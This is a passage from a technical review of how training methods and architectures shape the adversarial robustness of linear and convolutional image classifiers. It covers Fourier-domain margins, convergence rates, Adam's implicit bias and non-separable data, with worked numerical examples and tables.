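Measurements by Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that the spectrum of ordinary photographs may be fairly favourable. They trained linear models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the weights in the Fourier domain. The average Fourier-ℓ1 norm was about 2,232 for a fully connected model and 1,598 for one with full-width convolutions, while the ℓ2 norms were almost equal, at 547 and 545. If the score margins were also equal, the convolutional model would have a 40 per cent larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius and almost the same ℓ2 radius.

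For the fully connected model, the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is about 4 times the ℓ2 norm, compared with a maximum of about 55 times for 3,072 inputs. If this model were the separator with the largest ℓ2 radius, the bound above would limit the convolutional network's margin ratio to about 4. But the models did not meet the theorem's conditions. They chose among ten classes and labelled only about 41 per cent of test images correctly, and the published norms are not divided by score margins. An ℓ∞ attack also found shorter perturbations for the convolutional model, with an average ℓ2 norm of 17.5 compared with 20.8. This difference is in the direction of the fragility claim, but it is modest, and the attack did not search for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation.

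Ortega Caro and colleagues also found that the frequencies in successful perturbations differed between architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST. They attribute the MNIST result to a lack of useful high-frequency information in its handwritten digits.

### Shift-invariant classifiers as the extreme case

The dot example slightly modifies the one that Singla and colleagues used to study shift invariance. In their version, the background is exactly zero. The margins they report are twice the robust radii because they measure the full gap between the classes.

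Their theorem states that a linear classifier can separate all circularly shifted copies of two sets of training images if and only if every image in one set has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other. The separator with the largest ℓ2 margin then has equal weights.

The proof averages the score w·x over all d shifted copies of an image x, for any weights w. Over a full cycle of shifts, each pixel value is multiplied by each weight once, so the average depends only on the means of w and x. In Fourier terms, it is ŵ[0]·x̂[0]. This average lies between the lowest and highest scores among the copies. Any other frequencies in w make the scores vary around it, which can only bring the worst copy closer to the boundary, and they also increase the length of w.

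The same averaging works for other norms. Replacing w by the average of its shifted copies makes the weights equal, does not lower the smallest score margin over the shifted data, and does not increase any norm that shifts leave unchanged, which includes all the norms used here. When the data include every shift, equal weights are therefore maximally robust in Fourier-ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the margin ratio is 1 in each. Equal weights lose margin only relative to classifiers that need to label just the original images.

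For a single dot on a zero background, that comparison gives the worst ratios the bounds allow. Equal weights have an ℓ2 radius of 1/√d and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/d, while the best radius in both norms is 1, so the margin ratios are √d and d. But equal weights are optimal in the Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, with radii of 1/√d and 1 respectively.

All of the dot's Fourier coefficients have the same magnitude, so the shift-invariant classifier is one of many with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Adding the faint positive background makes it the only one. On these data, gradient descent therefore makes the linear convolutional network shift invariant, although its architecture does not require it.

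Singla and colleagues show that nonlinear networks can behave the same way. They analysed infinitely wide two-layer networks without offsets, using a theory that treats training as regression with a fixed kernel. When the training data are x and −x, both a fully connected network and a convolutional network that averages its outputs over all positions have linear boundaries. The fully connected network's weights are proportional to x, which gives the largest ℓ2 radius, while the convolutional network's weights are all equal. In their experiments with finite-width networks, the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was close to 1 for fully connected networks and about 1/√d for convolutional ones. The perturbation that fooled the fully connected network erased the dot and left a grey image, while the image that fooled the convolutional network still clearly showed the original dot.

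Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. In another experiment, they varied the spectrum of the data directly. They trained both kinds of network on lists of 2,000 numbers and measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. One dataset contained random orthogonal vectors, and the other contained waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other.

| Data and network | 50 examples per class | 100 examples per class | 200 examples per class |
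|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional networks were roughly three times less robust on random vectors, whose energy is spread over all frequencies, and two to three times more robust on single waves. This fits the spectral explanation but does not directly test the linear theory. Every wave in the dataset has a mean of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not have separated the classes, and the convolutional networks must have relied on their nonlinearity.

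Singla and colleagues suspected that shift invariance does harm by increasing the number of dimensions the training data occupy, since the shifted copies of a random vector fill the whole space while those of a wave stay within two dimensions. To separate the effect of dimension from that of the margin, they built a third dataset in which each class shares a common component of adjustable strength, and trained fully connected networks on it. With no common component, going from 50 to 200 examples per class reduced the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With a strong one, which kept the margin from shrinking as the examples added dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.181 to 0.170.

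## How close finite training comes to the predicted linear classifier

The limit theorems describe the classifier that training approaches if it never stops. When real training stops, the classifier can still be far from this limit, even if it has labelled every training point correctly for a long time.

### Experiments on Gaussian data

Faghri and colleagues measured how close finite training comes to the predicted classifier on small synthetic datasets. They drew inputs with 100 coordinates from a standard normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear classifier, so the data were linearly separable. The number of inputs ranged from 100 down to about three, which gave ratios d/n of coordinates to inputs from 1 to 32. They ran each method for 10,000 steps with three random seeds and tuned learning rates between 0.00001 and 50. They compared the results with the best possible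 radius, which they computed with a convex solver.

| Perturbation norm | Best training method | Best penalty on w |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Coordinate descent | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | ℓ2 |
| ℓ1 | Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network | Fourier-ℓ1 |

The theory predicts these winners. One sentence in the paper mistakenly credits coordinate descent with the ℓ2 optimum, but the corollary and the plotted results both give gradient descent.

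The differences between the methods grew with d/n. With few inputs, many hyperplanes separate the data, so the methods can produce very different ones. A calculation for a single input x gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A typical x has ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of about 80, 10 and 2.7, which are also the largest possible radii for a hyperplane through the origin. Gradient descent from zero produces weights proportional to x, whose ℓ∞ radius is 10²/80 = 1.25, less than half the largest possible. Coordinate descent uses only the largest coordinate, so its ℓ2 radius is 2.7 when 10 is possible.

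Some methods stopped slightly short of the convex solver's radius. Coordinate descent fell short because it converges more slowly than gradient descent, and the ℓ1 penalty because the theory requires a vanishing penalty but numerical errors prevented training with very small ones. The Fourier-ℓ1 penalty came close to the solver's Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, while the convolutional network approached it slowly and was still a little below it at the end. Faghri and colleagues call this gap small and suggest that limited training time may explain it.

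### Why the gap closes so slowly

With the exponential loss, the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so each step is smaller than the last and the weights w grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps t. The part of w that points in the wrong direction becomes less important only because the rest of w grows.

Suppose the training data are a uniformly bright image and its negative, scaled so that coefficient 0 of the bright image is 1. Gradient descent acts directly on w, with steps of size 1. It starts with ŵ[0] = 0 and a leftover weight of 1 at the fastest wave, which the images do not contain. After t steps ŵ[0] is about log t, and the leftover weight is still 1. The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is therefore about

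log t / (log t + 1),

while the best possible radius is 1. After 10,000 steps the radius is 0.90, and after a million it is 0.93. Reaching 0.99 would take about 10⁴³ steps.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in logistic regression, the error in the direction of w generally shrinks roughly as 1/log(1/loss), so halving the error requires squaring the loss. They offer this slow convergence as a reason why it can help to continue training long after the training error has reached zero, even if held-out loss is rising.

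Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that with a fixed step size, the margin converges no faster than 1/log t. They also showed that for linear models with the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to (log t)/√t. Ignoring constant factors, the two rates are nearly equal after 10,000 steps, at 0.11 and 0.09, but after 100 million steps they are 0.054 and 0.002.

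Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, list even faster methods for linear models. Scaling the step by the training loss can give a 1/t rate, and a method that repeatedly rescales the weights converges exponentially fast. They warn that in nonlinear networks such large steps may overshoot, and the accelerated methods may not have the same implicit bias.

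Their own theorem covers a nonlinear network with one input and two ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The network has to separate the points −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0, with a radius of 1. For almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent with a fixed step approaches this radius at the rate 1/log t and no faster. A common initialisation sets the offsets to zero, which puts the boundary at 0 as soon as the two weights have the right signs. Training then moves the boundary away from 0 before slowly bringing it back.

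Smorodinsky and colleagues trained from 10,000 random starts, and 2,368 runs reached a low loss. By their calculation, in more than a tenth of such runs the boundary ends up at least 1/d from 0, where d is the difference between the two weights. Bringing the radius within 0.01 of the best then requires d to be about 100. Since the weights grow logarithmically, that would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

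### Frequencies that the data do not contain

The leftover weight in the bright-image example eventually stops mattering because the rest of w grows without limit. In regression with the squared loss, training converges to finite weights, so any leftover weight keeps mattering however long training runs.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) analysed this case in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. Their linear model predicts a number from a signal in which some cosine frequencies are always zero. The weights at those frequencies never affect the training loss, so many solutions fit perfectly. An attacker, however, can add the missing frequencies. For a solution with zero training error, the average loss under the worst ℓ2 perturbation of length ε is

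½ε²‖w‖₂²,

so the most robust solution has zero weight at every absent frequency.

Gradient descent reaches the predicted linear classifier only if training starts with zero weight at the frequencies absent from the data. The gradient at those frequencies is exactly zero, so training leaves their starting weights unchanged. Sign gradient descent can add weight at absent frequencies even when training starts from zero, because taking the sign of the gradient at each pixel can introduce frequencies that the gradient did not contain. For example, the three-pixel gradient (1.2, 0.2, −0.8) has no component along the highest cosine frequency, which is proportional to (1, −2, 1), but its signs, (1, 1, −1), do.

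In the paper's numerical example, the signals have three frequencies, with variances 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, and the correct weights on the first two are 5 and 10. The weight on the absent frequency starts at 0.02, and gradient descent leaves it there. Sign gradient descent gives a worst-case loss 1.146 times as large as gradient descent does, which implies that this weight grew to about 4.3 in magnitude. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is then only 7 per cent larger than under gradient descent, but the sum of their magnitudes, which determines robustness when the attacker has a separate limit for each frequency, is 28 per cent larger.

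In classification, the starting weights stop mattering in the limit of long training, but the choice of training method still matters. If (1.2, 0.2, −0.8) is an input with label +1 and its negative has label −1, sign gradient descent moves w along (1, 1, −1) at every step. The frequency absent from these inputs then accounts for 22 per cent of the squared length of w, however long training continues. The resulting classifier is as robust as possible to ℓ1 perturbations, but less robust to ℓ2 perturbations than it could be.

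### The scale of the starting weights in a convolutional network

The two-layer convolutional network can converge even more slowly than a linear classifier trained directly, because its weaker frequencies shrink only relative to the strongest one, which grows faster.

In the two-pixel example with (10, 1) and (−10, −1), the network starts with coefficients of 1 in both layers, and the second coefficient of w is always the 9/11 power of the first. The second falls to a tenth of the total only when the first reaches about 177,000, at which point the score margin would be 1.5 million and the loss e^(−1,500,000). Because the score margin grows roughly as log t, the second frequency's share shrinks only as (log t)^(−2/11). This slow convergence reduces robustness only slightly here, because the second frequency is nearly as useful as the first. The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is 7.07 at the start, 7.64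 when the share reaches a tenth, and 7.78 in the limit.

The share reaches a tenth much earlier in training when the coefficients start smaller. If the coefficients in both layers start at 0.01 instead of 1, the share reaches a tenth when the loss is about 10⁻⁶⁵. If they start at 0.001, it does so when the loss is 0.22. Coefficients that start small have to grow many times over before the network can fit the data, and the frequencies separate during this growth.

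Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied the same trade-off in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*. They used diagonal networks, which treat pixels the way the convolutional network treats frequencies, and followed gradient flow until the loss reached a chosen value. When the initial weights are large, the network at first behaves like a linear classifier trained directly and moves toward the largest ℓ2 margin. It departs from this path only when log(1/loss) becomes comparable to the scale of the initial weights raised to the power of the number of layers. In a two-layer network, if the initial weights are ten times as large, log(1/loss) must be 100 times as large before the network departs from this path.

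A two-layer network then moves gradually from the ℓ2 solution to the ℓ1 solution, under a condition about which training points stay closest to the boundary. In simulations, Moroshko and colleagues found that even on tiny problems with moderate starting weights, the loss could have to fall well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before training reached the predicted limit. The 32-bit numbers common in neural network training can't represent a positive value that small.

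This also affects the fragility claim. In the earlier example of a bright dot on a background of 0.001, the limiting network has an ℓ2 margin ratio of about 16. The table gives the ratios at finite losses, assuming infinitely small training steps and starting coefficients that are positive and equal at all frequencies in both layers.

| Average training loss | Fourier-ℓ∞ ratio, start at 0.1 | ℓ2 ratio, start at 0.1 | Fourier-ℓ∞ ratio, start at 0.01 | ℓ2 ratio, start at 0.01 |
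|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.98 | 1.2 | 1.37 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.90 | 2.1 | 1.22 | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.55 | 7.4 | 1.07 | 15 |
| Limit | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The network trained from the larger initialization is still close to the ℓ2 optimum at a loss of 10⁻³, with only half the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius and almost no ℓ2 fragility. At the same loss, the network trained from the smaller initialization is already fragile and has most of the predicted Fourier resistance. On these data, the predicted resistance and the fragility develop together, and a network whose training stops early may have neither.

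Faghri and colleagues do not list the scale of the starting weights among the settings they tuned. A smaller scale might have brought their convolutional network closer to the Fourier-ℓ∞ optimum in the same 10,000 steps.

### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

Adam can reach tiny losses much faster than gradient descent. *Watch Your Step* analyses a continuous-time version of Adam without the small stability constant and shows that, unless the learning rate decays quickly, log(1/loss) grows in proportion to the number of steps. The rate depends on β₂, which sets how quickly past squared gradients fade from Adam's running average. At the common value of 0.999, log(1/loss) grows by about 0.0005 per step, so reaching a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 460,000 steps. Gradient descent with a fixed step size on a linear classifier would need on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

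But Adam's destination depends on the learning-rate schedule. Suppose the learning rate changes as t^a in a network with L layers.

- If a is below 1/L − 1, Adam favours a large margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm of the network's parameters.
- If a is between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2, the same holds provided the gradient settles into a fixed direction with no zero entries.
- If a is above 1/L − 1/2, Adam maximises a margin in a weighted ℓ2 norm whose weights depend on the early part of the run. For deep linear networks, no single norm describes all runs.

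With a constant learning rate, a = 0. A two-layer network is then exactly at the upper edge of the middle range, and a network with three or more layers has no fixed bias. Even where Adam favours the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters, the Fourier prediction does not follow. The same is true of sign gradient descent.

With Adam's usual stability constant of 10⁻⁸, the bias eventually returns to that of gradient descent, but this can happen very late. *Watch Your Step* reports experiments that used this constant to train three-layer nonlinear networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images. After training to a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or for a million steps, the ℓ∞ margins of the parameters still depended on the learning-rate schedule, and the fastest-decaying schedule gave the largest margin.

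### Kernel size and depth

The classifier that training approaches also depends on the architecture. If the filter is one pixel wide, the convolution multiplies the whole image by a single number. The smallest squared length of the parameters that produce w is then proportional to ‖w‖₂, so minimising the squared length gives the separator with the largest ℓ2 radius. With a full-width filter, the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w replaces ‖w‖₂.

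Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2022) worked out the cases in between in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*. For two-layer networks and images with one channel, each kernel size corresponds to a norm of w that can be computed with a semidefinite program (a type of convex problem). Using more filters doesn't change the norm. By the lemma on robust radii, the minimum-norm network for each kernel size resists its own kind of perturbation best. Gradient descent may not reach the minimum norm when the filters are narrow, because the general theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

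*The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studies how kernel size and depth affect the robustness of linear convolutional networks. It derives upper and lower bounds in terms of both and tests them on popular image datasets. Robustness fell as the kernels became wider and the networks deeper.

The implications for the fragility claim depend on the attack norm. Against ℓ2 perturbations, the minimum-norm network with one-pixel filters is already optimal, so wider filters can only match it or do worse, and the theory predicts a decline. Against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, a decline with kernel size would conflict with the theory for two layers, because the full-width network is optimal in the limit. It could also mean that training had stopped too early.

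The effect of depth fits Gunasekar and colleagues' result that deeper convolutional networks favour sparser spectra, which tend to help an ℓ∞ attacker.

The 2025 result thus supports the expectation that wide filters reduce spatial robustness, but a downward trend alone does not show that wide-filter classifiers are fragile. Robustness would trend downward whether the ℓ2 margin ratio rose from 1 to 1.1 or from 1 to 10 as the filters widened.

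## What survives when no hyperplane separates the data

Longer training brings a linear network closer to the predicted classifier only if some hyperplane separates the training data. A few wrong labels can prevent separation, and so can having many more images than pixels. Without separation, the distance formula still holds for each point, but the largest error-free radius no longer exists, and training moves the network toward a different classifier.

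### The share of points that withstand a perturbation

By the distance formula, a point withstands every perturbation of size up to ε exactly when its score margin is greater than ε·N\*(w), whatever the other points are. It follows that

share of points that withstand size ε = share of points with y(w·x + b) > ε·N\*(w).

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* plots the share of points that fail. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because the norm sets a single constant that divides every score margin.

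A training set has twenty points with one coordinate each: eight negative at 0, three positive at 1, one negative at 2 and eight positive at 5. The point at 2 makes the data non-separable. The table compares two classifiers that label everything above their boundary as positive.

| Boundary | Correct with no perturbation | Withstand size 1 | Withstand size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 40% | 40% |
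| 2.5 | 85% | 80% | 0% |

The more robust classifier changes twice as the perturbation size ε increases. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that the ranking also depends on ε for nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10. Of four networks trained for robustness, the adversarially trained one had the lowest error (38 per cent) against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/255 and the highest (92 per cent) against those of size 8/255.

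No classifier of the twenty points has a robust radius, because each misclassifies at least one point even without a perturbation. The margin ratio is therefore also meaningless here, and the equivalence between the largest radius, the largest margin and the smallest norm fails. Faghri and colleagues remark that the margin problem doesn't need separable data, because a classifier can satisfy the constraints with a negative ε, but the useless w = 0 is then an optimal solution.

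Requiring N\*(w) = 1 excludes w = 0, but then the worst errors alone determine the boundary. For the twenty points, the boundary lies at 1.5, halfway between the three positive points at 1 and the negative point at 2. This boundary misclassifies all four, although a boundary at 0.5 would make only one error.

### One minimiser for every architecture

The logistic loss of a point is log(1 + exp(−score margin)). On separable data, scaling up a separating w always lowers the total loss, so the loss has no minimiser. If w misclassifies a point, scaling w up eventually raises the total loss, because the loss on that point keeps growing.

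In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) show that the condition for a unique finite minimiser is that every nonzero w gives at least one point a negative score margin. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, assume only that every w leaves some score margin at or below zero and that the inputs span the whole space. This is slightly too weak to guarantee a finite minimiser. Without an offset, an all-black image, with every pixel at zero, has a score margin of zero for every w. Adding such an image to a separable dataset satisfies their condition, but w still grows without bound because the other images are separable.

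Gunasekar and colleagues point out that training a fully connected linear network and training a full-width convolutional one minimise the same loss over the same set of w. If the minimiser is unique, every method that reaches it returns the same w, so the predicted contrast between the two architectures disappears, along with the differences between gradient descent, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent.

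Suppose the two-pixel image (3, 1) appears four times in the training data, three times with label +1 and once with −1. The image (−2, −5) also appears four times, three times with label −1 and once with +1. The classifiers have no offset. If we delete the two examples with minority labels, the data are separable, and the theorems predict weights along (3, 1) for the fully connected network and along (1, 1) for the convolutional one.

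With all eight labels, the logistic loss is lowest when each image's score gives odds of 3 to 1 for its majority label, so the first image scores log 3 and the second scores −log 3. Only w = (4, 1)·(log 3)/13, about (0.34, 0.08), gives these scores. The table lists the distance to the boundary for the majority copies of each image.

| Direction of w | Fourier-ℓ∞, image (3, 1) | Fourier-ℓ∞, image (−2, −5) | ℓ2, image (3, 1) | ℓ2, image (−2, −5) |
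|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): convolutional, minority labels deleted | 2.83 | 4.95 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| (3, 1): fully connected, minority labels deleted | 2.36 | 2.59 | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| (4, 1): either network, all labels | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

The direction (1, 1) would still protect these copies better against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, but minimising the loss no longer produces it. The table also illustrates another result by Risse and colleagues, that the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another. The curves for (1, 1) and (3, 1) cross in ℓ2, but (1, 1) is never worse in Fourier-ℓ∞.

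### When training does not reach the minimiser

Gradient descent on w reaches the minimiser from any starting point if its step size is below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss. Meng and colleagues show that larger steps can make it cycle endlessly, even when they are small enough for it to converge from near the minimiser. With one weight, steps of up to 1/λ guarantee convergence from any starting point, where λ is the curvature at the minimiser, but with more weights no fixed fraction of 1/λ guarantees this for all datasets. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that the datasets constructed to produce these cycles contain very large examples that act as outliers.

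For a convolutional network, the loss is not convex in the filter and final weights. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves that gradient flow on linear convolutional networks always converges to a critical point for certain losses, including the squared loss, under a mild condition on the data. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, need not be a minimum. In the two-layer network, the gradient is zero if, at each frequency, either both layers' coefficients are zero or the loss can't be lowered by changing ŵ[k]. So each critical point is the best classifier that uses some subset of the frequencies.

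If a missing frequency would help, a small change to both layers at that frequency lowers the loss, so the critical point is a saddle and training normally leaves it, though training can stay nearby for a while. In the two-pixel example, a network with very small positive starting coefficients first learns to use overall brightness and comes close to (0.19, 0.19), the best classifier that uses only coefficient 0. It moves to (0.34, 0.08) later, so if training stops early, the classifier still points in the direction (1, 1).

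CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so a linear model almost certainly can't fit all the labels. The limit theorem therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in Fourier-ℓ1 norm that Ortega Caro and colleagues measured between linear models on CIFAR-10. Unfinished training is another possible cause.

### Data that are separable in some directions only

The architectures can still learn different w if the loss has more than one minimiser. Suppose the only training image is (10, 1), which appears three times with the label +1 and once with −1. Every w that gives it a score of log 3 minimises the loss. Gradient descent on w from zero converges to a multiple of (10, 1), whose second Fourier coefficient makes up 45 per cent of its Fourier-ℓ1 norm. In a convolutional network whose coefficients all start at 0.001, trained with very small steps, that share is about 11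 per cent. As in regression, w stays finite, so the starting weights affect the result however long training runs.

Many datasets combine contradictory labels with points that a hyperplane could separate. Ji and Telgarsky's main theorem covers this case for gradient descent acting directly on w from zero. Their construction works as follows:

1. Put a point in the separable part if some direction u gives it a positive score margin and gives no training point a negative one.
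2. Let S be the space spanned by the remaining points. Restricted to S, the loss on these points has a unique finite minimiser v̄.
3. Among directions orthogonal to S, let ū be the one with the largest ℓ2 margin on the separable part.

Gradient descent then approaches the ray v̄ + rū, with r growing like log t. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, the squared distance to v̄ within S falls roughly as (log t)²/√t, while the squared error in direction falls more slowly, as (log log t)/log t. The implicit bias described in earlier sections therefore persists only in the directions that the contradictory points do not constrain.

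For example, suppose the image (1, 0) appears three times with label +1 and once with label −1, and add (2, 3) with label +1 and (−2, −3) with label −1. The first weight converges to log 3, about 1.10, because of the conflicting labels on (1, 0). The second weight grows without bound, so the direction of w approaches (0, 1). The copies of (1, 0) labeled +1 keep a score of about 1.10 while the norm of w increases, so longer training makes them less robust. Their ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.48 when the second weight is 2 and 0.26 when it is 4, and it approaches zero as training continues.

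Here S leaves only one dimension free, so any method that drives the loss to its lowest possible value ends with the same direction. If at least two dimensions were free, a convolutional network could end with a different direction from a fully connected one, but Ji and Telgarsky's theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks.

### A separate budget for each point

One way to restore a notion of maximal robustness is to tolerate some loss. Faghri and colleagues define a version in which one fixes a level ξ and looks for the classifier with the largest ε whose average worst-case loss is at most ξ. The attacker may change every point by up to ε. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score margin), and an offset added to their formula, the condition for a linear classifier is

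average of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε·N\*(w)) ≤ ξ.

The dual norm is inside the loss because the attack lowers each score margin by ε·N\*(w). On the twenty points with one coordinate, the solutions are:

| Allowed average loss ξ | Largest ε | Boundary | Correct with no perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 0.9 | unlimited | none, all points labelled positive | 55% |

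When ξ is below 0.2, no classifier meets the condition. At 0.3 the boundary moves from 0.5 to 2.5, which misclassifies the three positive points at 1 but puts the boundary farther from the two large groups. At 0.9 the classifier can give every input the same label, so no perturbation has any effect. Choosing ξ therefore means choosing how much accuracy to give up for robustness, a trade-off that did not arise under the original definition on separable data.

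The ε in this table also doesn't measure how large a perturbation the correctly classified points can withstand. At ξ = 0.25, ε is 0.1, but 95 per cent of the points withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.5. The negative point at 2 uses up the whole allowance, and increasing w to protect the other points increases its loss.

Faghri and colleagues say they don't pursue this version because ξ is arbitrary and a norm inside the loss makes the problem harder to solve. The second reason is less serious than it sounds, because the average loss is convex in w and b for a fixed ε and never falls as ε increases, so one can find the largest ε by repeatedly halving an interval.

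### One budget for all the points

Penalising the norm outside the loss corresponds to a different attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who may change all the training points but whose perturbation sizes must add up to at most c. If the data are non-separable, they prove that for every w and b

worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss without an attack + c·N\*(w).

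Changing point i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most N(δᵢ)·N\*(w), so however the attacker divides a budget of c among the points, the total loss rises by at most c·N\*(w). The attacker can reach this bound by using the whole budget on a point that the classifier already gets wrong. That point's hinge loss is already positive, so every drop in its score margin raises the loss by the same amount.

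Non-separability guarantees that such a point exists for every classifier. On separable data, the formula can overstate the loss an attacker can cause. With a positive point at 1, a negative point at −1, w = 3 and no offset, both score margins are 3. An attacker with c = 0.5 can lower one of them to 1.5, which still gives a hinge loss of zero, but the formula gives a loss of 1.5. Xu and colleagues note that the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

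The best classifier can differ between the two attackers even when their budgets have the same total. For the same twenty points, the table gives each boundary's lowest worst-case total hinge loss under a limit of 0.1 per point and under a shared budget of 2.

| Boundary | Limit of 0.1 per point | Shared budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The per-point attacker can't affect points whose score margins are far above 1. The shared-budget attacker can move the single point at 2 by the full 2 units, twenty times the per-point limit, which does more damage when w is large. But limits of c on each of n points would allow a total of nc, which Xu and colleagues consider too pessimistic for noise-like disturbances.

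The attack that attains the bound worsens an existing error and causes no new ones. The equivalence therefore concerns the loss and doesn't determine how many points an attacker could flip. Per-point limits are closer to the usual attack on a deployed classifier, where the attacker can alter each image a little, regardless of changes to the others.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, prove a similar result for the logistic loss that holds whether or not the data are separable. Their attacker may change the distribution of the training data by moving it an average distance of at most ε, but may not change the labels. The worst average loss is the ordinary average loss plus ε·N\*(w). The attacker approaches this value by moving a tiny fraction of the data extremely far, to where the logistic loss is almost linear. The survey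 *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) also equates the penalty's weight with the attacker's budget.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues warn that assuming fixed labels is unrealistic in most applications. This matters here because wrong labels are one of the main reasons data are not separable. If the attacker can also change labels at a finite cost, the worst case may include another term.

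### Weight decay restores the contrast

A penalty on the norm of w also makes the architecture matter again. As noted earlier, weight decay on the two-layer convolutional network is equivalent to a Fourier-ℓ1 penalty on w. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) also derives this equivalence, which doesn't require separable data. On a two-layer fully connected network, weight decay is equivalent to an ℓ2 penalty instead.

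In the example with eight labels, both networks converge to the direction (4, 1) without a penalty. When weight decay equivalent to 0.1 times the norm is added to the average logistic loss, the fully connected minimiser moves to about (0.24, 0.12), close to the direction (2, 1). The convolutional minimiser moves to about (0.17, 0.17), which is the direction (1, 1) that the theory predicted for the correct labels alone.

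A result of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues implies that this convolutional network minimises the worst-case logistic loss against an attacker whose perturbations have an average Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.1. Such an attacker can leave most images unchanged and alter a few greatly, so the result guarantees no robustness radius for any single image.

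## Unseen inputs and adversarial training

Even when the data are separable and training reaches its limit, the optimality result covers only the training points. The distance formula is still exact for a new image, but the theorem guarantees only that the distance from the boundary to the closest training point is as large as possible. A classifier can maximise this distance without having the best robust test accuracy, which is the share of new inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε.

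Suppose each input is a single number, with positive inputs uniformly distributed between 1 and 5 and negative inputs between −5 and −1. A training set contains the positive points 3 and 5 and the negative points −1 and −4. The boundary at 1 has the largest training radius, which is 2. A boundary at 0 has a training radius of only 1, but it withstands perturbations of size 0.9 on every new input. With the boundary at 1, such perturbations can flip every positive input below 1.9, which is 22.5 per cent of that class.

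### Ordinary error and boundary error

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) splits the robust test error into two parts. The ordinary error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Both parts are easy to compute if the classifier has no offset, the coordinates of the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and some true weights w₀ determine the labels. The ordinary error is the angle between w and w₀ divided by 180 degrees. The score w·x has a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖w‖₂, so the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is the probability that a standard normal number has a magnitude below

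ε · N\*(w)/‖w‖₂.

For inputs of 784 pixels, a classifier with equal weights on only four pixels has a ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ of 2, and an attacker using ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1 can change its prediction on 16 per cent of inputs. With equal weights on all the pixels, the ratio is 28 and the attacker can change the prediction on 99.5 per cent of inputs. Robust test accuracy thus depends on this ratio and on the angle between w and w₀, and the training radius determines neither.

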